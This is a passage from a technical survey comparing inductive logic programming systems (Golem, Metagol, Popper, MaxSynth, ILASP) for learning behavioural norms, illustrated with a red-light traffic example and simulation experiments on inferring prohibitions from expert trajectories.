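*Towards a system based on asymmetric relative minimal generalisation* (Muggleton, Santos and Tamaddoni-Nezhad, 2009) illustrates the problem with a standard puzzle about trains. The correct rule is that a train is eastbound if it has a car that is short and closed. Golem can't use the predicate `has_car`, because a train has several cars, so its generalisation of two trains follows a chain of cars and requires the third to be short and closed. The restriction also kept Golem from learning chemical properties from descriptions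 of atoms and bonds. The 2009 paper's alternative starts with the most specific rule for one example and deletes conditions until the rule covers another example. The rule can never grow, so determinacy is unnecessary, but the result depends on which example comes first.

Within these limits, Golem can learn relations. Cropper and Dumančić quote one of its rules from drug design, which predicts that one drug is more active than another by comparing their properties. It is harder for Golem to learn recursion, in which a predicate appears in its own definition. Golem has learned recursive programs such as quicksort, but Muggleton calls the process awkward, partly because Golem cannot use a newly hypothesised simple case as background knowledge.

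Golem's user must supply positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge as facts. The user must therefore expand a general definition, such as one for the distance between two cars, into a table of its consequences for every relevant pair of cars at every moment. Muggleton reports that the need for such a large table hampered Golem in a project on qualitative physics. Golem also does not create new predicates, so the user must provide every concept the norm needs.

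### Filling in templates

Metagol carries out meta-interpretive learning, the subject of Muggleton, Lin and Tamaddoni-Nezhad's *Meta-Interpretive Learning of Higher-Order Dyadic Datalog*. Its user supplies metarules, which are rules with variables in place of predicates. One of them, the chain metarule, is

`P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B).`

Substituting `grandparent` for `P` and `mother` for both `Q` and `R` gives the rule that A is B's grandparent if A is the mother of C and C is the mother of B.

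Metagol finds rules by trying to prove the positive examples:

1. It takes a positive example and checks whether the background knowledge, together with any rules it has already built, entails the example.
2. If not, it matches the example with the head of a metarule, chooses predicates for the body, and tries to prove the body in the same way. The choices that complete the proof form a new rule.
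3. Once it has proved all the positive examples, it tests the program on the negative ones. If the program entails any of them, Metagol goes back and tries other choices.

Metagol first looks for a program with one rule, then for one with two, and so on. This iterative deepening guarantees that the program it returns has as few rules as possible. When the limit is d rules, Metagol may introduce d − 1 new predicates. According to Muggleton and colleagues, when learning recursive grammars, meta-interpretive learning searched 100 to 1,000 times faster than leading ILP systems of the time.

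### Inventing "goes on red"

Suppose the user gives Metagol a single template,

`P(A) :- Q(A), R(A).`

and, for now, a vocabulary without car colour and weather. With a limit of one rule, Metagol can prove both `forbidden(s4)` and `forbidden(s5)` from any two of `at_junction`, `red` and `goes`. However, each combination also covers a permitted pair, since the norm needs all three conditions.

Metagol then allows two rules and one new predicate, which it names `forbidden_1` after the target. If it chooses `at_junction` for `Q` and the new predicate for `R`, it has to prove `forbidden_1(s4)`, and it uses the same template again. Only the combination of `red` and `goes` excludes all three permitted pairs:

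`forbidden(A) :- at_junction(A), forbidden_1(A).`
`forbidden_1(A) :- red(A), goes(A).`

The invented predicate means "goes on red". Under this template, a norm with n conditions needs n − 1 rules and n − 2 invented predicates. Short templates require more invented predicates. Muggleton and colleagues consider this an advantage because the program can reuse them elsewhere.

With colour and weather back in the vocabulary, the template causes a problem. Another program with two rules also fits all five pairs:

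`forbidden(A) :- at_junction(A), blue_car(A).`
`forbidden(A) :- at_junction(A), raining(A).`

A preference for fewer rules favours the norm when the norm fits into one rule, but here both programs have two, so the preference doesn't help. Cropper and Dumančić describe Metagol as trying background predicates before it invents one, so it would probably find the program about blue cars and rain first. With a three-condition template, `P(A) :- Q(A), R(A), S(A).`, the preference would favour the norm again, because the norm would need one rule and the other program two.

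Choosing templates is therefore the main demand on the user. With too many templates, the search becomes intractable, and with too few, Metagol may be unable to express the right rule. Cropper (2019) notes that templates whose predicates take one argument can never produce `grandparent`, which relates two people. For the same reason, the template in the traffic example cannot express a norm about giving way. That would take a template such as `P(A) :- Q(A), R(B,A).`

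*Cropper and Dumančić* recommend Metagol only when the user already knows the general form of the solution. Learning the templates too can reduce this burden. In *Meta-Interpretive Learning as Metarule Specialisation* (2021), the system TOIL starts with a looser template, in which the conditions need not share any variables, and derives the chain metarule from examples of a simple grammar.

Given suitable templates, Metagol handles relations between two agents without Golem's determinacy restriction, so it doesn't matter in the family example that a mother may have several children. It is poorly suited to predicates with more than two arguments, so a norm about one car passing between two others would be difficult to learn. Metagol is also good at learning recursive rules. From facts about mothers and fathers, it can invent `parent` and use it in a recursive definition of `ancestor`. A traffic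 norm with the same structure is that a driver must wait if the driver of the car ahead must wait.

### Whether invented predicates help a reader

An invented predicate can shorten a program by identifying a useful concept. Defining `grandparent` directly from `mother` and `father` takes four rules, one for each combination. With an invented predicate that means "parent", it takes three. Most readers will recognise the concept from its definition. A predicate that means "goes on red" could be similarly useful in a traffic code with several rules about red lights.

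The name `forbidden_1` is less helpful, because it suggests a type of forbidden action, but the predicate is also true of the permitted pair s3, in which the car is away from the junction. A language model could suggest a better name, but the choice of which conditions to group would still be arbitrary. If Metagol had tried the predicates in another order, it could have invented "at a junction on red", which is also true of a driver who waits, or "goes at a junction". All three versions forbid the same pairs, but each gives the reader a different impression of what the norm is about.

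Readers can avoid this problem by replacing `forbidden_1(A)` with its definition, which gives the original rule with three conditions. For a norm this short, the expanded rule is probably easier to understand and dispute. In a longer program, expanding every invented predicate could produce many repetitive rules, and recursive predicates can't be expanded completely.

Cropper and Dumančić cite a 2018 experimental study in which learned rules improved people's understanding. They add that researchers still need to work out when this happens, especially now that more systems invent predicates.

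### One mislabelled step

Suppose a silver car runs a red light at a junction on a dry day, nobody notices, and the log records the step as permitted. The true norm now covers a negative example. Golem allows no such errors by default, so it rejects the generalisation of s4 and s5 and leaves the two violations as separate facts. Metagol returns the program about blue cars and rain, which fits the new data perfectly, or returns nothing if its vocabulary leaves out colour and weather.

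Golem has a noise setting for such cases, which limits how many negative examples each rule may cover. If the user sets it to 1, Golem can accept the norm despite the mislabelled step. But the same setting can do harm when the labels are correct, because it would also allow the rule without `at_junction(X)`, which covers only one permitted pair, s3. Basic Metagol has no such tolerance, although researchers have adapted it for Bayesian inference.

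The opposite error is to label a permitted step as forbidden. Suppose the log records s2, in which the driver goes on green, as a violation. Both systems then learn that going at a junction is forbidden whatever the colour of the light, because this rule covers s2, s4 and s5 but not s1 or s3.

More data would help Golem but not Metagol. If the log also contains a correctly labelled pair with the same facts as s2, the false rule covers a permitted example. Golem then learns the true norm from s4 and s5 and leaves s2 as a separate fact. Metagol, with the single template, returns nothing because it cannot build a rule that separates two pairs with identical facts.

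### Robot strategies and game rules

Neither system appears to have learned norms from agent trajectories. Muggleton describes applications of Golem to satellite faults, protein structure and drug activity, but none to recordings of agents. Cropper and Dumančić's survey of ILP applications mentions no study that used either system to learn norms.

Researchers have used Metagol to learn robot strategies, including recursive strategies, and a later version accounts for how efficiently a strategy uses resources. A strategy describes a way to reach a goal, but it does not make other ways wrong.

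Learning the rules of games is closer to learning norms. *Inductive general game playing* (2019) tests whether ILP systems can learn these rules from recorded play, including the predicate `legal`, which defines the moves a player may make. Metagol received nine general metarules and some special ones. It could also use negated versions of the background predicates, such as "does not kill". Someone learning traffic norms could add "the police do not wave the car on" in the same way, which would let Metagol express the exception in s6, but they would have to think of the exception in advance.

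Flynn (2020), in *Inducing game rules from varying quality game play*, ran a similar test on 36 games. The recordings came from random players and from Sancho, a program that won a general game-playing competition in 2014. Flynn trained three ILP systems on eight recorded games at a time, with a limit of 15 minutes per predicate, and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentages of positive and negative examples classified correctly. A rule that is always true therefore scores 50%.

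Metagol scored 51% whether the players were random, skilled or mixed. Aleph scored 65% to 72%, and ILASP, whose rules can contain "not", scored 71% to 73%. Metagol never learned `legal`, and the programs it learned were at most two or three lines long, such as a rule that the move counter goes up by one each turn. Training on 16 or 24 games did not help. Flynn points out that Metagol returns nothing unless its program fits every training example, so a single special move can prevent it from learning an otherwise correct rule. The time limit and the choice of metarules may also have limited what it learned.

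Metagol did badly even though it had much better labels than a traffic camera could provide. The game server recorded every legal move in each state, including those the player did not choose, and Flynn counted all other moves as illegal. But rules for legal moves are often more complex than the red-light norm, so Metagol's failure here doesn't mean it would fail on short norms.

The recordings also contained patterns that a learner could mistake for rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player chooses to cooperate or defect, Sancho always defected. If Flynn had counted every unchosen move as illegal, a system trained on Sancho's games could have learned that cooperation is against the rules. A related problem did occur with the predicate for the end of a game. Random players usually played until they reached the maximum number of moves, so the systems learned that a game ends at that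 move. Flynn removed this predicate from the experiment.

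## Popper: learning from rules that fail

Metagol keeps no record of the rules that fail during its search and may try the same rule again. In *Learning programs by learning from failures*, Cropper and Morel (2020) introduced Popper, an ILP system that uses each failure to exclude related hypotheses without testing them. They named it after the philosopher Karl Popper, whose idea of falsification inspired it. On the five traffic pairs, Popper needs only 11 tests, but it may still return the program about blue cars and rain.

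### Generate, test and constrain

Popper's user supplies examples, background knowledge and a list of the predicates that rules may contain, along with limits on the number of variables, conditions and rules. Unlike Metagol's user, they do not have to write templates. Popper then repeats three steps:

1. **Generate.** Popper uses answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming that allows "not" in rules and computes the consistent sets of conclusions, called answer sets. Popper's ASP program describes the hypotheses within the user's limits, and each answer set represents one of them.
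2. **Test.** The Prolog system checks which examples the hypothesis entails. If it entails all the positive examples and none of the negative ones, Popper returns it and stops.
3. **Constrain.** Otherwise, Popper adds a constraint to the ASP program that removes the failed hypothesis and others related to it.

Popper starts with the smallest hypotheses, measuring size by the number of atoms, including rule heads. When no hypotheses of one size remain, it moves on to the next size.

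### Why one failure excludes many hypotheses

Hypothesis G is a generalisation of hypothesis H if, for every rule in H, G contains a rule that subsumes it. H is then a specialisation of G. Deleting a condition from a rule or adding a new rule generalises a hypothesis, and the reverse changes specialise it.

A generalisation of a hypothesis entails everything the hypothesis entails. So if a hypothesis covers a negative example, all its generalisations do too, and Popper discards them. If a hypothesis misses a positive example, all its specialisations do too, and Popper discards those. When a hypothesis fails in both ways, Popper discards both its generalisations and its specialisations.

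Popper can discard more programs when a hypothesis covers no positive examples. Such a hypothesis adds nothing to a larger program, so Popper removes every program that contains it or a specialisation of it. This is safe only if the rules do not depend on each other. In a recursive program, a rule that covers none of the examples by itself may provide the base case that another rule needs.

### Running the loop on the traffic pairs

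For pairs s1 to s5, the target is `forbidden` and the seven predicates are `at_junction`, `red`, `green`, `goes`, `waits`, `raining` and `blue_car`. With one variable and up to three conditions, there are 7 + 21 + 35 = 63 possible rules. Combining two of these rules gives another 1,953 hypotheses.

Suppose Popper first tests `forbidden(X) :- red(X).`, which covers both violations but also the permitted pairs s1 and s3. Popper discards the rule and the 62 pairs of rules that include it, since those pairs are all generalisations of it. Next it tests `forbidden(X) :- raining(X).`, which covers s5 but misses s4. Popper discards this rule and its specialisations, which removes all 22 rules that mention rain. After two tests, 40 of the 63 single rules remain.

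The table shows what happens when Popper tests all seven rules that have one condition.

| Condition | Violations covered | Permitted pairs covered | What Popper discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `at_junction` | s4, s5 | s1, s2 | generalisations |
| `red` | s4, s5 | s1, s3 | generalisations |
| `goes` | s4, s5 | s2, s3 | generalisations |
| `raining` | s5 | none | specialisations |
| `blue_car` | s4 | none | specialisations |
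| `green` | none | s2 | every program with a rule that requires `green` |
| `waits` | none | s1 | every program with a rule that requires `waits` |

Four of the 63 rules now remain, and they use only `at_junction`, `red` and `goes`. Each of the three that combine two of these conditions covers a permitted pair, so they fail too. Of the 56 hypotheses of size 4, only the norm and the pair of rules about blue cars and rain remain. Both fit the data, so Popper returns whichever the ASP solver generates first.

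### The smallest correct program

Cropper and Morel prove that Popper returns a correct program of the smallest possible size if its hypothesis space contains one. The proof assumes that every hypothesis in the space terminates when Prolog runs it. The result holds because Popper tries smaller programs first and its constraints never remove a smallest correct program. "Correct" here means only that the program fits the labelled examples, so the proof does not establish that the program is a norm.

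Later versions of Popper always choose the wrong program in the traffic example. *Symmetry breaking for inductive logic programming* (2025) describes an additional stage that combines rules that each cover at least one positive example and no negative ones. The rules about blue cars and rain both qualify, and together they cover s4 and s5. Popper then searches only for programs smaller than the best one so far, according to the algorithm in *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming* (Hocquette and Cropper, 2026). The norm is the same size as the combined program, so the search excludes it.

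In other cases the norm is larger than the competing rule. If it had rained during both violations, `forbidden(X) :- raining(X).` would fit the data with two atoms, while the norm has four. Golem could return either rule, depending on the order in which it deleted conditions, but Popper would always return the one about rain. If s6 is added, which the norm misclassifies, the smallest correct program is also the one about blue cars and rain.

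Apart from collecting more varied recordings, users can restrict the form of the rules. Popper lets users write their own constraints on whole programs, and norms concern actions, so a user could require every rule to mention `goes` or `waits`:

`acts(C) :- body_literal(C,goes,1,_).`
`acts(C) :- body_literal(C,waits,1,_).`
`:- clause(C), not acts(C).`

The first two lines define a rule C as acceptable if `goes` or `waits` is among its conditions, and the third excludes any program that contains an unacceptable rule. The program about blue cars and rain now needs two more atoms, so the norm is the unique smallest program. This constraint would not be enough if it had rained during both violations, because "going in the rain is forbidden" has only three atoms.

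### Tolerating a mislabelled step

The first version of Popper requires a perfect fit, so a single wrong label can exclude the norm. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2021) relaxed this requirement in a system called Noisy Popper, but it could learn only small programs. Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data*, built a more capable version called MaxSynth. It follows the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which prefers the hypothesis that gives the shortest description of the data. The description includes both the rules and the exceptions to them:

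cost(h) = size(h) + fn(h) + fp(h)

Here fn(h) is the number of positive examples that hypothesis h misses, and fp(h) is the number of negative examples it covers.

Suppose a longer log contains ten recorded violations at red lights. Three involve blue cars in dry weather, three involve other cars in the rain, and four involve silver cars in dry weather. The log also contains ten permitted steps like s1, ten like s2 and ten like s3. It wrongly records an eleventh violation, by a silver car in dry weather, as permitted.

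| Hypothesis | Size | Missed violations | Permitted steps covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Going at a junction on red | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Blue car, or raining | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| At a junction on red | 3 | 0 | 11 | 14 |

The norm has the lowest cost, so MaxSynth returns it and treats the unnoticed violation as an error. The first version of Popper would find no program, because the unnoticed violation has the same facts as four of the recorded ones. The norm would still have the lowest cost with three such unnoticed violations, and with four it would tie with the rules about blue cars and rain.

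The formula assigns the same cost to a wrong label and a legitimate exception. If the police had waved the eleventh car through, its label would be correct, but MaxSynth would still treat it as an error. Even if rules could include "unless the police wave the car on", this condition would add one atom and remove one error, leaving the cost at 5. The condition lowers the cost only if the log contains at least two such cases.

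MDL also favours a rule only when there are enough violations to justify it. In the original example, having no rules has a cost of 2 and the norm has a cost of 4, so MaxSynth would return no rules. The norm has the lower cost only when there are at least five recorded violations. Hocquette and colleagues note that users can weight the three parts of the cost differently. If each missed violation counted as 3, having no rules would have a cost of 6, and the norm would have the lower cost with only two violations. This weight expresses how much the user trusts the recorded violations.

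Because MaxSynth tolerates errors, it can't discard every generalisation of a rule that covers a negative example, since one of them may still have the best (lowest) score. It discards a generalisation only if it would score higher than having no rules. In the longer log, `forbidden(X) :- red(X).` covers 21 permitted steps. Its generalisations cover them too, so they all score above 10, the score for having no rules, and MaxSynth can discard them. MaxSynth also keeps imperfect rules and uses a MaxSAT solver, an optimisation program, to find the combination with the lowest score.

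### Times and accuracies

One of Cropper and Morel's experiments closely resembles the red-light example. A player wins by pressing a particular set of buttons, and the system must learn which ones from 200 winning and 200 losing examples. Given one minute, Popper learned rules with ten conditions whether there were 20 buttons or 200. Without its learned constraints, it learned rules with at most three conditions for 20 buttons and one for 200. With 20 buttons, Metagol took 50 seconds to learn a four-condition rule that Popper learned in one second, but Aleph was faster than Popper when the rule had nine or ten conditions.

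Popper also did well on ten list tasks, such as finding the last element or checking whether a list is sorted. It learned from ten positive and ten negative examples, took between 0.2 and 36 seconds, and scored 98% to 100% on new examples. The version without learned constraints failed to solve six of the ten tasks within five minutes. Popper still found a solution when Cropper and Morel increased the number of examples for one task to 20,000. Its learning time grew in proportion to the number of examples, which suggests that it could handle a large log of trajectories.

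Hocquette and colleagues compared MaxSynth with Popper on 42 tasks, many of which had 10% or 20% of their training labels flipped. MaxSynth was significantly more accurate on 25 tasks and significantly less accurate on four. When learning the rules of rock-paper-scissors with 20% of labels flipped, it reached 100% accuracy, compared with 59% for Popper and 50% for Aleph. On another game task, its constraints reduced the number of programs it tested from 21,025 to 136 and the learning time from 109 seconds to 2.

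On the same game task without any wrong labels, MaxSynth returned the wrong program because it minimises the sum of program size and training errors. The correct program had 11 atoms and no errors, for a total of 11, while a program with five atoms missed only two positive training examples, for a total of 7. The smaller program scored 75% on new examples, while Popper found the correct program and scored 100%. MaxSynth could drop rarely used clauses from a norm in the same way.

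Hocquette and Cropper later tested Popper with seven cost functions on more than 1,000 tasks from 25 domains. Minimising errors first and size second gave the best or joint-best accuracy in 15 domains, and MDL did in ten. MDL was the most accurate with more than 100 positive examples, but significantly worse than the other cost functions with fewer than ten. Recorded violations are often scarce, so MDL may be a poor choice for learning prohibitions.

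With fewer than 100 positive examples, the most accurate cost functions minimised missed positive examples before anything else. They also tended to produce rules that were too general. If the target is `forbidden`, such rules would prohibit some acceptable behaviour.

The same experiments tested whether smaller programs are more accurate on new examples. When two programs made equally few training errors, choosing the smaller one raised accuracy by one percentage point on Zendo but lowered it by four on data about Alzheimer's drugs. Across all the domains, the effect was statistically significant on artificial data but not on real data. Hocquette and Cropper suggest that artificial tasks often have simple underlying rules. Some traffic norms are simple too, but a preference for small programs would be less reliable for a set of norms with many exceptions.

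### Exceptions and numbers

The first version of Popper learns only definite clauses, so it cannot state the exception in s6. Cerna and Cropper, in *Generalisation through Negation and Predicate Invention*, present a system called NOPI that learns rules containing "not" and can also invent predicates. It supports stratified negation, in which no predicate depends on its own negation. In principle, a system like this could learn:

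`forbidden(X) :- at_junction(X), red(X), goes(X), not police_wave(X).`

A program that combines negation with invented predicates can also state conditions about every member of a group. For example, a rule might let a driver go if every vehicle on the right is waiting. The program can define an invented predicate as "some vehicle on the right is moving", then permit the driver to go if it is false.

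Many norms, such as speed limits, depend on numbers. A numerical extension of Popper first builds a rule with a gap for the number, such as "driving faster than N is forbidden". It then uses the examples to derive inequalities for N and fills the gap with any value that satisfies them. If drivers at 44 and 48 km/h were within the limit and drivers at 52 and 61 km/h were over it, N could be any value from 48 up to, but not including, 52. The true limit may be 50, but these four examples do not determine it.

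### Faster search and recent uses

Norms about several agents require a much larger search. Suppose the traffic vocabulary also includes `on_right`, and rules may mention a second vehicle. The number of possible conditions rises from seven to 18, and the number of ways to choose one to three of them rises from 63 to 987. Cropper and Morel found that the maximum number of variables in a rule strongly affected Popper's learning time.

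Much of the later work on Popper aims to reduce this search. Morel and Cropper (2023), in *Learning Logic Programs by Explaining Their Failures*, analyse in more detail why a program failed, which makes the constraints more precise and learning faster. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) reduces the space before the search begins. In the traffic example, this could remove the 12 rules that require a light to be both red and green or a car to both go and wait. The 2025 work on symmetry breaking avoids testing equivalent versions of the same hypothesis and also works with MaxSynth.

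*Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) uses a criterion related to MDL that allows learning from positive examples alone, which could help when the log contains no violations. With `permitted` as the target, a recording of compliant drivers provides only positive examples, although the learner would still have to decide how far to generalise from them. The method also lets users state in advance how many labels they expect to be wrong.

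Two projects use Popper to learn rules that restrict behaviour. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) learns an ordered sequence of task rules from demonstrations and uses them to constrain a robot's planning. Like the robot strategies that Metagol learned, these rules are not norms. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) learns a table of how relations combine, for example that a mother's brother is an uncle, and uses it to check a language model's reasoning step by step. The table classifies steps as valid or invalid based on the meanings of the relations, not on a community's judgement of behaviour.

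## Inferring prohibitions from the behaviour of compliant experts

The most complete experiment on learning norms from recordings of agents combines constraint inference with ILASP, an ILP system whose rules can contain "not". Compliant drivers never provide examples of forbidden behaviour, so constraint inference supplies them. Using "not" allows rules to have exceptions, such as the police signal in s6.

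### Exceptions, answer sets and integrity constraints

To exclude s6, the red-light norm needs one more condition, `not waved_on(X)`, where `waved_on` is the predicate for the police signal and "not" again means "cannot be shown". The norm still covers s4 and s5, which have no `waved_on` fact. It is now a defeasible rule, which holds unless an exception or a stronger rule overrides it. Definite clauses cannot work this way, because adding a fact to a definite program never removes a conclusion, whereas adding `waved_on(s4)` here would remove `forbidden(s4)`. If the camera misses the police officer, the record will lack the `waved_on` fact and the rule will forbid a legal move.

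A program with "not" can have several answer sets, or none. Take a car at a red light that can either go or wait:

```
at_junction.  red.
goes :- not waits.
waits :- not goes.
```

The test for an answer set first deletes every rule with a "not" condition that the candidate set of atoms contradicts, then removes the "not" conditions from the other rules. The candidate is an answer set if the remaining program produces exactly that set. If the candidate contains `goes` but not `waits`, the rule for waiting is deleted and `goes` becomes a fact, so the candidate passes. The set with `waits` alone passes for the same reason. A set with both fails because both rules are deleted and nothing produces either action, and a set with neither fails because the program produces both.

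An integrity constraint is a rule without a head. It removes every answer set that satisfies its body:

`:- at_junction, red, goes, not waved_on.`

This constraint leaves only the answer set in which the car waits. If we also add the fact `waved_on`, the car is again permitted to go. The answer sets list the actions permitted at that moment, and the constraint states the norm.

Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* distinguishes reasons that make a norm irrelevant from reasons that reinstate it. For example, a pedestrian on the crossing could reinstate the ban on going even though the police are waving cars through. In ASP, `not excused` would replace `not waved_on` in the constraint, with a second rule for the excuse:

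`excused :- waved_on, not pedestrian.`

Such reasons are hard to list by hand, so the thesis also proposes an algorithm that extracts them from data.

### How ILASP learns a norm with an exception

*The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2020) describes how ILASP learns answer set programs from examples that describe answer sets. For each positive example, the background knowledge and the hypothesis together must have at least one matching answer set, and they must have none that matches a negative example. An example can also include its own facts, which apply only to that example.

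For the traffic pairs, the permitted moments are positive examples and the forbidden moments are negative ones, each with its recorded facts. ILASP then searches for the program with the fewest literals (atoms with or without "not") that satisfies all the examples.

If the vocabulary leaves out car colour and weather, a constraint for all six pairs needs four literals, one to exclude each permitted pair. ILASP can find three other constraints as short as the one above, because it can use `not green` instead of `red` and `not waits` instead of `goes`. All four fit the recorded pairs equally well. But if the lights at a junction are out, `not green` is true, so the versions that use it would stop every car there indefinitely. Allowing "not" in rules therefore also creates new ways to misstate the norm. Users can reduce this risk by allowing "not" only with certain predicates, such as `waved_on`.

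When the vocabulary includes car colour and weather, ILASP returns `:- blue_car.` and `:- raining.`, because these constraints fit all six pairs with only two literals in total.

ILASP does not treat missing behaviour as forbidden. Law and colleagues illustrate this with three coins. After two rounds of flips in which the first coin always lands on heads, ILASP learns that every coin can land on either side. A user who becomes convinced that the first coin never lands on tails has to add a negative example for ILASP to learn the exception. When learning norms, someone must likewise decide that the absence of a behaviour is significant, and constraint inference automates this decision.

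Each example can also have a penalty for leaving it unexplained. ILASP then minimises program length plus the penalties, much as MaxSynth does, except that the user can weight each example separately. A violation confirmed by a police report could have a higher penalty than one inferred from a traffic camera. According to *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* (2018), the ILASP3 version can learn from artificial data with many wrong labels.

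### Revising norms from event traces

Researchers applied ILP to norms and event traces well before these experiments with reinforcement learning. In *Normative Design using Inductive Learning* (2011), Corapi, Russo and colleagues built a tool for people who write the rules of online communities. The designer supplies draft rules and use cases. Each use case pairs a sequence of events with the outcomes the rules should produce, such as which events count as violations. If the rules produce different outcomes, the tool proposes changes to the draft.

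The example is a file-sharing system in which members who download a block of a file must share a block before they download again. VIP members are exempt. Charlie downloads twice without sharing, which is allowed because he is a VIP. Alice downloads at steps 5 and 6 without sharing in between, which is a violation. The draft rules lack the VIP exemption and a rule for misuse, and they contain a mistyped variable name.

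To find exceptions, the tool adds a condition of the form "not an exception" to each rule it may revise, then uses ILP to learn when the exception applies. It can also delete conditions or add rules, and it searches for a revision with as few changes as possible. In the file-sharing example, it learns that a member's permission to download ends after each download unless the member is a VIP, and expresses this exception by adding the condition `not isVIP(X)` to the rule.

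The first revision added this exception but dealt with the typing error by deleting the faulty condition. The resulting rules produced unwanted violations at every step. The use case had ruled out certain violations but had not required that there be no others. After the designer added this requirement and the expected misuse, the tool corrected the variable name and added the missing rule. The tool took 23 seconds to generate this revision.

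The designer decides what counts as a violation and which proposed revision to accept, so the tool does not have to infer norms from behaviour. This avoids confusing norms with habits, but the designer must already know the correct outcomes. Corapi and colleagues prove that the revisions converge on the intended rules if the designer eventually supplies a complete set of use cases and the language bias can express those rules. They demonstrate the method only on this system and do not measure how well it handles new cases.

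### From a missing action to a rule

The traffic rules in Baert's 2025 thesis, such as the ban on driving east past a red light, come from work that Baert published with Sam Leroux and Pieter Simoens in 2023. Their method starts with trajectories of compliant experts, a model of the environment without norms, background knowledge, and a list of the conditions that rules may use. It repeats the following steps:

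1. **Find the nominal policy.** The method works out how an agent would pursue the goal under the constraints found so far. At first there are none.
2. **Infer a constraint.** Among the state-action pairs that no expert trajectory contains, it forbids the one that the nominal policy produces most often. If a state has no permitted actions left, it also forbids actions that could lead there.
3. **Learn rules.** It translates the expert pairs into positive examples and the forbidden pairs into negative ones. ILASP then learns a set of integrity constraints.
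4. **Map the rules back.** The method finds every state-action pair that the new rules exclude, adds these pairs to the forbidden set and removes the actions from the model.

The user decides how many times to repeat the loop.

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player has to move a stack of disks to another peg without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, the nominal policy breaks this rule and finishes in five moves instead of the seven that a legal solution requires. On its second move, it places the middle disk on the smallest one. The experts never reach the position that follows its third move, so the method forbids it. ILASP generalises this to

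`:- V1 < V2; on(V1,V2).`

Baert separates conditions with semicolons, which here mean "and". The largest disk has the lowest number, so the rule forbids any disk from being above a smaller one. Three disks can be stacked on three pegs in 60 ways, and this rule excludes the 33 illegal ones. But the search was easy, because ILASP could only use conditions that state that one disk is above another or compare disk numbers.

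The other experiments use SUMO, a traffic simulator. At the junction with traffic lights, cars move on a grid of five by five cells. With 25 positions, two states of the lights and five actions, there are 250 possible state-action pairs. The method learned 13 rules, of which one keeps cars on the road, eight prevent them from leaving it, and four cover red lights. One of the four is the ban on driving east past a red light:

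`:- beforeJunction(west); go(east); tls1.`

There are four such rules because the predicates name compass directions. With a predicate for "the light ahead is red", one rule could replace all four. Baert similarly suggests describing states from the driver's point of view to reduce the number of possible rules.

Together, the 13 rules forbid 196 of the 250 pairs. Inferring these one at a time would take up to 196 repetitions, while the runs that Baert plots for this junction use at most ten. The drawback of generalising is that the method can never withdraw a prohibition that was too broad. Once a rule forbids a pair, that pair becomes a negative example in the next repetition, so ILASP can no longer learn a program that permits it.

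At another junction, the lights are replaced by a norm of giving way to cars from the right. The method learned

`:- carOnTheRight; not go(zero).`

Here `go(zero)` means standing still, so any other action is forbidden when a car is on the right. The rule does not mention the junction, so it is correct only if the definition of `carOnTheRight` excludes cars that are in the next lane. The same program contains `:- go(west).`, which forbids driving west anywhere. All the roads in that simulation are one-way, so the rule fits the data, but it would be wrong on most other road layouts.

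### More trajectories, fewer false rules

Baert tested how many trajectories the method needs, using up to 50 and averaging over 20 trials. The thesis defines accuracy as the fraction of pairs that are misclassified. This is an error rate, but the plotted values are close to 1 when the rules are good, so the plots must show 1 minus this fraction. The accuracy scale starts at 0.7 for the junction with lights and at 0.97 for the one without.

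The plotted false positive rates also conflict with Baert's definition, which is the share of all state-action pairs that the rules wrongly forbid. For the junction without lights, the axis for this rate reaches 0.6, while the accuracy axis starts at 0.97. If the rules wrongly forbade 60% of all pairs, accuracy could not exceed 40%. The plotted rate probably uses a smaller denominator, such as the number of permitted pairs, so the trends are more informative than the exact values.

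Even a correctly calculated accuracy would be a poor measure of whether a program had learned the red-light norm. Of the 196 forbidden pairs at that junction, 160 involve a car that is already off the road and 32 involve a car leaving it. Only four involve running a red light. A program with no red-light rules could still classify 246 of the 250 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 98.4%.

False prohibitions became less common as the number of trajectories increased. With few trajectories, the method can learn the false ban on being in front of a red light, described earlier. For the cell west of the junction, this ban is

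`:- beforeJunction(west); tls1.`

The false rule has two literals and the true rule has three, so ILASP favours the false one. The false rule leaves a car in that cell with no permitted actions, so the method may also forbid the actions that lead there, even though driving up to a junction is legal.

The false rule includes the true prohibition, so it does not make the program wrongly permit more violations. This explains why, at the junction with lights, wrong permissions first became more common as the number of trajectories rose, then less common. A few extra trajectories ruled out some of the overly broad prohibitions but were not enough to produce the correct ones. The learned rules forbade fewer pairs with 15 trajectories than with 30.

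Repeating the loop too few times misses real prohibitions, while repeating it many times with little data adds false ones. Baert could compare different settings because the correct rules were known, but someone learning the norms of an unfamiliar community could not check their results this way.

Readable rules help here, since anyone who knows traffic law would notice that a ban on waiting at a red light is wrong. Such mistakes are harder to notice when the norms are unfamiliar. Li and colleagues observed a related error in one of their NormGym tests. The hidden norm banned the use of a certain door, but GPT-5.6 Sol took the other agents' unpunished habit of pausing after every move as evidence of norms about queueing and right of way.

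The SUMO experiments do not test whether the method can separate norms from habits. The simulator's own control software drove the cars, although Baert presents the method as a way to learn from human trajectories. The software follows the traffic rules, and each valid trajectory was equally likely. The simulated drivers therefore had no shared habits, such as avoiding a toll bridge, that the method could have wrongly learned as norms.

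### Violation rates with and without rules

Baert then gave the learned rules to agents trained with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action in each state. At every step, an agent received a penalty equal to its distance from the goal, at most 4, and a penalty of 10 if it broke a traffic rule. One group of agents had no prior knowledge. A second group could not take the individual actions that constraint inference had forbidden, and a third could not take any action that the learned rules excluded. The table shows the probability that an agent broke at least one rule, averaged over 400 agents.

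| Prior knowledge | Lights, training | Lights, testing | Priority to the right, training | Priority to the right, testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.036 | 0.13 | 0.0043 |
| Inferred constraints without rules | 0.25 | 0.011 | 0.09 | 0.0036 |
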